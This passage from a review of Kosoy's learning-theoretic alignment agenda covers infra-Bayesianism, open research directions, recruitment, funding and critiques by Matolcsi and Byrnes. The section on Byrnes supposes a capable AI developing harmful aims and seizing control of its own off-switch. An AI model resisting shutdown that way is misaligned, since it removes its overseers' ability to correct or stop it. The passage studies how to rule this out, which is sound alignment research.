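None of the posts Kosoy published between the overview and June 2025 mentions any of the nine directions without a reported result in its title. Her papers are also on other subjects. One with Appel, in PMLR's *Proceedings of Thirty Eighth Conference on Learning Theory*, is about regret bounds, and another, *Ambiguous Online Learning*, is listed in the *Conference Program* for the 2026 meeting. *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (Kosoy, 2025) lists possible projects,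 including metacognitive agents and ambidistributions but none of the nine directions, though the list wasn't exhaustive.

People may still have worked on the directions without a reported result. Kosoy often describes new ideas in short comments that aren't in her list of posts, as she did with ambidistributions. Students may have tried a problem and given up, and academics outside the agenda may have solved part of a problem under another name.

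Directions 4 and 5 were alternatives to infra-Bayesianism for dealing with nonrealizability. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that a version of prediction with the Solomonoff prior can learn a predictable part of a sequence, such as every second bit, even if no program could produce the rest. Direction 4 was to extend this to patterns with randomness and to agents that act. Direction 5 would accept a permanent loss in proportion to the error of the best hypothesis:

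regret(T) ≤ (a term that grows more slowly than T) + c × T × d.

Here d is the distance between the true environment and the nearest hypothesis, and c is a constant. If c × d is 0.01, the agent loses at most about 0.01 units per step in the long run. Zanette and colleagues had already proved a bound of this form in a different setting.

Two other directions would make guarantees possible in a world that isn't fully reversible. Under Direction 8, a robot that can safely handle everything in one room might learn from those objects how to handle similar ones elsewhere. Its performance would be judged only against policies whose safety it could have discovered. Direction 10 separates a background that the agent can't influence from a foreground that it can. A farmer, for instance, can't control the weather but can choose a different crop next year. Regret would depend on how easily the agent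 can move around the foreground, however complicated the background is.

Direction 12 was Kosoy's response to the password game. It relies on "sophistication", a measure of how much of an object's description is structure and how much is noise. One describes a string x as the output of a program p, which must halt on every input, when given the input y. The description must be almost as short as possible:

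length(p) + length(y) ≤ K(x) + a small allowance,

where K(x) is the length of the shortest description of x. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest p that meets this condition. A record of a million coin tosses takes about a million bits to describe, but its sophistication is tiny because p only has to copy y. Kosoy hoped for regret bounds that count the structure and the noise separately.

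The last three directions concern cooperation. Direction 13 asks whether learning agents settle into an equilibrium when they almost never meet the same opponent twice. Direction 14 assumes that players choose better strategies more often than worse ones, but not always. Suppose players in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma choose between constant defection and tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Against a constant defector, defection earns 100 and tit-for-tat earns 99. If a lead of 10 units makes a strategy e (about 2.7) times as likely, players will choose tit-for-tat about 48% of the time. Against this mix of opponents, tit-for-tat earns about 147 and defection about 101, so the share of defectors falls to about 1%.

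Kosoy conjectured that something similar happens in every repeated game if the strategies are finite automata with enough states. A proof would have to cover many more strategies than these two, including unconditional cooperation, which defectors can exploit.

Direction 15 begins with exact copies of one agent that play different roles. Each copy can reason that the others will choose the same policy it does. Suppose a deal gives one role 5 units and takes 3 from the other. A copy that considers both roles equally likely expects to gain 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 3 = 1 unit, so it accepts. Kosoy wanted to make such reasoning learnable and extend it to agents with different goals. Haggling is an alternative that doesn't require the players to be similar copies, though she hasn't said that it replaces Direction 15.

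### A problem that already had a name

In Direction 9, Kosoy defined a "unifilar MDP", in which the agent doesn't see the environment's state but could work it out from past actions and observations if it knew the rules. For example, a coffee machine might need cleaning after every hundredth cup. It looks the same after the 40th cup as after the 99th, so a user has to discover that the count matters.

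Ortner and colleagues had a regret bound for learners that aren't given a representation of their environment, but it grows with the number of possible representations, which can be enormous. For example, ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 different observations, which can be sorted into two groups in 2^1,024 ways. Kosoy wanted a bound that depends instead on the number of states, the number of actions and the diameter.

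She later added a note to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that other researchers already knew these environments as regular decision processes, and cited Ronca and De Giacomo. She also noted that the password game arises in regular decision processes with few states. A 20-bit password requires only about 40 states, which record how many bits the agent has typed and whether all of them were right. The number of actions and the diameter are also small, yet the agent must still search by brute force. So no bound that grows modestly with these three quantities can hold for every such environment.

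Ronca and De Giacomo avoid the problem by assuming that random behaviour has a high probability of reaching every state. Random typing almost never produces a 20-bit password, so their assumption rules the game out. Kosoy considers it too restrictive but useful as a starting point. Direction 9 is partly met because a theory of learning exists under this stronger assumption.

A list of open problems can include some that were solved without its author knowing, so it can overstate how new a result would be. Here the definition and part of the theory already existed, so they shouldn't count as evidence of how fast Kosoy's group works. The list can also understate how hard a problem is. Kosoy had proposed Direction 9 as a first step towards a theory of how agents learn to represent the world, but it already contained the password problem that she had assigned to Direction 12.

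The rediscovery is weak evidence that the definition is a natural one, since two groups arrived at it independently. Gabor also used a version of it without probabilities for the hypotheses in haggling.

The overview groups Directions 9 to 12 under one heading. Other researchers had already worked on two of them, Direction 9 through regular decision processes and Direction 11 through Foster and his collaborators' coefficient. It therefore makes sense to search the academic literature before starting on Direction 10 or 12. The same applies to part of Direction 5, where Kosoy warned that she hadn't surveyed the literature thoroughly and that the results might already exist.

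## Researchers, money and the pace of work

Nine of the 18 directions have no reported result, perhaps because too few people work on them. In April 2023, Kosoy wrote that progress had been "pretty good" for the hours worked, and she hoped that recruitment would speed it up significantly. Newcomers have since produced several results, but Kosoy's laboratory still had only two researchers when she last described it. Nobody has published figures that would confirm her assessment of progress or show that recruitment sped it up.

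### Testing the two claims

Testing the claim about person-hours would require knowing how long people worked, how to compare results of different importance, and how fast similar programmes move. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* has no figures for any of these.

The closest thing to a record of hours is from August 2020, when Appel and Kosoy, posting as Diffractor and Vanessa, introduced infra-Bayesianism as the product of five months' work. That is at most ten person-months, which seems quick for a theory with its own versions of probability, updating and decision-making. They published eight posts in two days, five of which were proofs, but they now advise newcomers to start elsewhere because the notation is obsolete and they didn't write the posts as teaching material.

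Kosoy made her claim about recruitment in reply to Nate Soares of MIRI, who had argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a programme gains little from more people. Kosoy thought her agenda was an exception because it has many well-defined problems that people can work on at the same time.

The possible gain depends on how much of the work has to go through her. If one person must do a share s of the work, and n researchers can divide the rest equally, the work speeds up by a factor of

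1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

With s = 0.2, five researchers are 2.8 times as fast as one, and no team, however large, can be more than five times as fast. With s = 0.05, five researchers are 4.2 times as fast and 20 are about ten times as fast. Kosoy didn't estimate s, but it was probably large in 2020, when she originated almost all of the ideas.

### Output since 2020

LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page listed 58 posts by 10 April 2025: nine from 2020, nine from 2021, 12 from 2022, 18 from 2023, six from 2024 and four from early 2025. The peak in 2023 is poor evidence of faster research, because eight of that year's posts explained or criticised the existing theory, or were part of a contest to explain it.

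Counting only mathematical work is more informative. In the 32 months before the overview, Kosoy and Appel posted eight mathematical articles on the subject, not counting separate posts of proofs. In the 26 months after it, nine articles or papers on the agenda's mathematics appeared, including two that aren't on LessWrong's list. The rate rose from about three a year to about four.

At least six people wrote the later works: Kosoy, Appel, Szűcs, Gabor, Cataltepe and Ogren. The number of contributors thus grew faster than the number of publications. Output per hour may still have risen, because students typically join for a few months and a paper usually takes more work than a post. The publication count also gives Kosoy's thesis the same weight as a short article. It includes a post by Appel that came out eight days after the overview, so later recruitment can't have contributed much to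 that post.

Another of the nine, *Infra-Bayesian Logic*, is from July 2023, so someone worked on the subject of Direction 1.3 after the overview. However, Kosoy didn't mention the post among the new publications in her review comment.

### Attempts to find people

Kosoy had started recruiting well before 2023. She posted a job explaining infra-Bayesianism on 23 March 2022 and another for a mathematician on 19 April 2022, and later marked both as closed. It isn't known whether she filled either job. Two teaching resources followed in September 2022, a set of exercises and a series of videos for beginners, but there is no evidence that either came from the first job.

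Also in September 2022, Kosoy announced a prize and a "fast track to alignment research" at ALTER, an Israeli organisation where she directs AI research. She wrote in the overview that the prize was meant to encourage work on the agenda and that she expected the overview to help competitors. At least one person, Lorxus, entered, posting a submission on 30 September 2023. Lorxus had already written an explanation of infra-Bayesianism of about 12,000 words. No announcement of a winner was found.

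Mentoring has the clearest results. Kosoy advertised a track on the theory of agents in the MATS training programme on 31 October 2023, and Cataltepe's work on string machines and Gabor's on haggling both appeared within seven months. The two students tackled unrelated problems, as Kosoy had said newcomers could, and she later wrote that Gabor's approach seemed the most promising for interactions among several agents. This is good evidence that extra researchers contribute something, but weaker evidence that the work can grow without limit, because Kosoy supervised both students and Gabor was developing one of her drafts.

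Kosoy also tried to make people less dependent on her for learning the subject. She posted *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* in November 2023 for people who want to study on their own, and later commented there that she kept using it with her MATS scholars. In October 2024 she released Ogren's edited recordings of her lectures to the winter 2024 group. Szűcs and Alex Flint helped organise another recorded course, on statistical learning theory, with homework and lecture notes. None of these sources records how many people finished the material or went on to do research.

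In February 2025, Kosoy asked who would be interested in a mentorship programme devoted to the agenda. Participants would choose a project from her list and work on it alone or in a group. One reader asked to see the list first, because applying would take significant time. The call has since closed, and no report has been found on whether the programme ran.

In her review comment on the overview, Kosoy wrote that there were still more problems ready to work on than researchers, and that the number of "(competent) researchers" was still the bottleneck. A new recruit needs advanced mathematics, some knowledge of learning theory and enough independence to make progress on problems whose right formulation may be unknown. Advertising more widely helps only if it reaches such people or if recruits can be trained to this level.

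### CORAL and its money

Kosoy now leads the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). She is also a doctoral student at the Technion, where her research is the same as her work for CORAL and ALTER.

In her undated proposal on the funding site Manifund, Kosoy said that she and Appel were CORAL's whole team and asked for money to hire a third researcher for about a year. The sum she sought is not known, but it would cover salary, employment costs, administration and conference travel. She planned to find and train the researcher, then write papers with them on compositional learning, metacognitive agents or interactions among several agents. In March 2026, Manifund listed the proposal as "Not funded", with $0 raised and no comments.

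Although the request failed, the agenda had other funding. Kosoy reported spending about $400,000 in the previous year. The money came from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a donor lottery, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Some of these grants went to Kosoy personally rather than to CORAL. Split equally between her and Appel, the whole sum would have been $200,000 each, but she gave no breakdown.

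Kosoy may have found the money for a third researcher elsewhere, and one unsuccessful request is weak evidence of what funders think of the agenda. Still, it is some evidence against the idea that competent researchers are the only bottleneck, since CORAL had to find both a suitable person and the money to pay them. Two of the three ways Kosoy thought the project might fail, finding nobody suitable or hiring someone not skilled enough, would have remained even if donors had paid for everything.

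### The promised textbook

Some time before September 2022, Appel reviewed the 2020 introduction and wrote that he still endorsed it. He said his current project was a "living textbook" that would explain everything from scratch and that he would keep updating with new findings. He gave no date for finishing it.

Appel thought he could now explain much of the theory better than the original posts did, and gave the "Nirvana trick" as an example. The trick lets an infra-Bayesian agent handle Newcomb's problem. In this version, one box holds $1,000, and another holds $1,000,000 only if the agent was predicted to leave the first. The agent considers one world for each prediction, and pretends that proving the prediction wrong would earn it an infinite reward. It judges each action by its worst case, which is therefore always a world where the prediction is right. Leaving the first box guarantees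 $1,000,000, while taking both guarantees only $1,000.

In 2020 this looked like a "weird hack that happens to work". Appel later found that it follows naturally from the most elegant version of the mathematics. A count of papers does not measure this kind of progress, which can make a theory easier to learn and extend.

When a reader asked for a public version of the textbook, Appel recommended his exercises instead, describing them as basically the textbook's exercise section. He thought that reinventing much of the theory by solving problems would help readers remember it. But the exercises had little motivation or philosophy, and he hadn't calibrated their difficulty. To improve them, he needed people to work through the whole set, but few had. The first part came out on 1 September 2022. Neither a second part nor the rest of the textbook has been found, so the expectation counts as partly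 met.

Brittany Gelb has since filled much of the gap. Appel and Kosoy now recommend her *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* in place of their own introduction. She began the series in May 2025 with *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, which explains why an agent's prior can't include every possible environment. The second part teaches ordinary reinforcement learning, including regret and traps, so readers don't need to know it already. The third introduces convex sets of probability distributions as hypotheses. The fourth extends Markov decision processes to imprecise transitions and gives an algorithm for planning over a limited number of steps. The last part goes beyond sets of distributions and covers repeated versions of Newcomb's problem and similar puzzles.

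Some readers wanted simpler explanations. One wrote that they had repeatedly given up on presentations of infra-Bayesianism, though they suspected it contained something worth understanding. In March 2023, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, offered $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory. A clear textbook in 2022 might have helped the agenda recruit, but nobody has measured how many capable people the old posts put off.

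### David Matolcsi's criticisms

Matolcsi published *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* on 28 February 2023, before the overview and most of the regret results. In a technical companion published the same day, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, he concluded that the general guarantees then provable for infra-Bayesian learners were "pretty weak". He still found it plausible that the theory brought researchers closer to solving the problem.

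Later work addresses much of this criticism. Kosoy's 2024 thesis has a strong bound for one family of bandit problems, and she presented it as a reason to be more confident that infra-Bayesianism is viable. Her 2025 paper with Appel has upper and lower bounds for a much wider range of problems. Neither deals with traps, and the general algorithm isn't efficient, so Matolcsi could still reasonably doubt that such guarantees will apply to a powerful AI in the real world.

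He also questioned whether advanced AIs will resemble infra-Bayesian agents. Kosoy guessed that they would, in that infra-Bayesianism might be the superior alternative to ordinary probability and decision theory that a highly capable agent would use. Matolcsi didn't know, but could easily imagine that the first AIs to threaten the world would not be very coherent. Real agents would at best approximate the ideal, but Kosoy expected it to provide useful insights into them.

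This disagreement is about which systems people will build, so no theorem about infra-Bayesian agents can settle it. Progress would require a result that still holds when an agent is only approximately infra-Bayesian, and evidence that a real system is close enough to infra-Bayesian for the result to apply, but neither is known.

He also argued, in a separate post in April 2023, that infra-Bayesianism leads naturally to the monotonicity principle and that this is a problem. Kosoy agreed that it was serious. In a 2025 article, Ogren offers a way to avoid the problem, though the effect on learning is unknown.

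Other readers worried that planning for the worst case would make an agent too pessimistic. One asked why an agent choosing between slot machines shouldn't ignore the possibility that a meteor might crash through the ceiling. Appel replied that it usually can, because the agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis and then averages over hypotheses according to its prior. Suppose the agent gives 95% to an ordinary game, with machines that pay 0.6 and 0.5, and 5% to a hypothesis under which it may die whatever it does. The machines score 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 and 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, so the meteor doesn't affect the choice.

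The reader objected that some actions, such as saying goodbye to loved ones, would still have value if the meteor came. Appel agreed that the agent might do something small, like calling its parents. If the call loses 0.01 in the ordinary world and gains 0.3 if the meteor comes, the expected gain is 0.05 × 0.3 − 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0055. Spending the whole day on farewells would give up far too much in the ordinary world. But Appel conceded that if the agent has no estimate of the meteor's probability, it will plan for the meteor. Infra-Bayesianism is therefore only as sensible as the hypotheses and weights it starts with, which is another reason the agenda needs a good prior.

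### Starting from guarantees or from algorithms

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, published *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* in September 2021. He said he had low confidence in it and included Kosoy's replies. He wrote that most safety researchers start with an algorithm that might lead to general intelligence and try to make it safe. Byrnes starts with the human brain's learning algorithms, and others start with deep learning. In his account, Kosoy starts with desiderata, precise conditions that would make an AI safe, and then looks for algorithms that provably satisfy them.

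His example of her method is delegative reinforcement learning, which addresses traps. An AI and a person share one keyboard, and at each step the AI either presses a key or lets the person do it. Kosoy assumes that the person never falls into a trap and at least sometimes makes the best move. The AI takes only actions it is fairly confident the person could take in the same situation, and it lets the person act less often as it learns. Kosoy proved a regret bound for this arrangement without assuming that the world resets or contains no traps. The result relies heavily on the person's competence, but the common complaint that regret bounds ignore irreversible mistakes does not apply to it.

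Byrnes came to think that the difference in starting points matters less than it seems. He disagrees more deeply with Kosoy about how to rule out particular failures, such as an AI seizing control of its own off-switch. On his reading, Kosoy would do this indirectly, by proving a regret bound that guarantees the AI will score well. If seizing the switch leads to a poor score, the AI therefore won't seize it.

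Byrnes doubts that this will work for the most capable systems. He expects them to improve their models of the world by planning what to think about next, much as they plan actions. Such an AI could develop harmful aims while it is still learning how the world works. Researchers would then have to rule out those aims before they could prove any regret bound, so they couldn't rely on the bound to do it.

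Kosoy answered that she was "not making any strong claims about what the algorithms are doing". Many kinds of algorithm might satisfy a regret bound, including some that look nothing like Bayesian reasoning. Q-learning, a simple reinforcement learning method, satisfies a version of one. She said people can prove little about related deep-learning methods because they understand deep learning so poorly.

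This supports the choice of test, but it doesn't show that anyone can prove the bound for an AI that directs its own thinking. Kosoy's later work on metacognitive agents is closer to the systems Byrnes has in mind, since those agents choose which programs to run and learn from them. A proven guarantee for such an agent would be a strong answer to his objection, but none is known so far.

The two positions have become closer on another point. Byrnes saw infra-Bayesianism and prediction markets as two ways to cope with nonrealizability, because both allow hypotheses that predict only some things. He preferred markets because he thought they were closer to how the brain works, and he worried that infra-Bayesianism might take too much computation. Kosoy replied that markets only make forecasts, whereas infra-Bayesianism also covers action, and that she saw no reason to think infra-Bayesianism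 was harder to compute. In 2025, she and Appel used a prediction market inside an infra-Bayesian learner, so the two ideas are compatible, as Byrnes had thought possible, but his worry about computation remains.

Byrnes called Kosoy's work great and thought she should "absolutely carry on". He also commented on a draft of the 2023 overview, as did Abram Demski, another researcher on the theory of agents.

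### Whether the theory can be ready soon

In 2025, a commenter discussing a proposal by Demski doubted that anyone could complete a theory of agents "any time soon", and was unsure whether it was possible at all. The commenter expected that any version of infra-Bayesianism able to compete with language models would be a modest change to how companies train them, perhaps to make them more cautious in unfamiliar situations. Such a change might preserve few of the theorems. The commenter also doubted that results for environments without traps would help make a language model safe.

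Kosoy replied that she didn't think safer language-model agents were a viable route to aligned AI. She wanted to develop the theory first to find out which routes are promising. She declined to discuss practical versions of infra-Bayesianism in public because she thought spreading the ideas could be dangerous. That caution may be justified, but it makes it harder for outsiders to judge how close the theory is to practical use.

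She then clarified what she meant by completing the theory. Information theory is complete in her sense because it exists and engineers can use it to design communication systems. Complexity theory is too, even though its central conjectures remain unproved, because researchers know what computational complexity is and can determine it for many problems. She added that "create" would have been a better word than "complete". The commenter apparently accepted this. Her clarification sets a much easier standard to meet, since the agenda could succeed with many of its questions unanswered, but it doesn't include an estimate of how many years the work will take.

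Reviewers of the 2023 overview were more favourable. One called it a strong argument for the importance of mathematical theory to alignment, had recommended it to mathematicians, and expected the agenda to rise in status. This reviewer also thought that if AI systems come to do alignment research, Kosoy's problems might be among the main things they should work on. The shortage of researchers would then matter much less, although people would still have to choose good definitions and check that a proof is about the right thing. Another reviewer found the agenda "aesthetically nice" but thought this kind of theory was overrated compared with approaches that rely on automated research. A third praised the agenda's combination of theory and evidence, and wanted it joined with more practical work on supervising and controlling AI. All three were judging the agenda's promise, and none estimated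 how fast it would progress.

Whether the agenda is moving fast enough depends on when advanced AI arrives. Kosoy wrote in the 2025 discussion that two years would be too short for any method to reduce the danger much, but that it was "more likely than not that we actually have >15 years", which would put the deadline after 2040. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus listed October 2032 as the forecast date for the first general AI system, based on about 1,900 forecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median expert forecast of 2050, for a demanding definition of general AI and on the assumption that it arrives before 2100. At about four articles or papers a year, the agenda would produce roughly 25 more by October 2032 and 100 by 2050. Nobody knows how many it needs, but the same pace could be adequate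 for the later date and far too slow for the earlier one.
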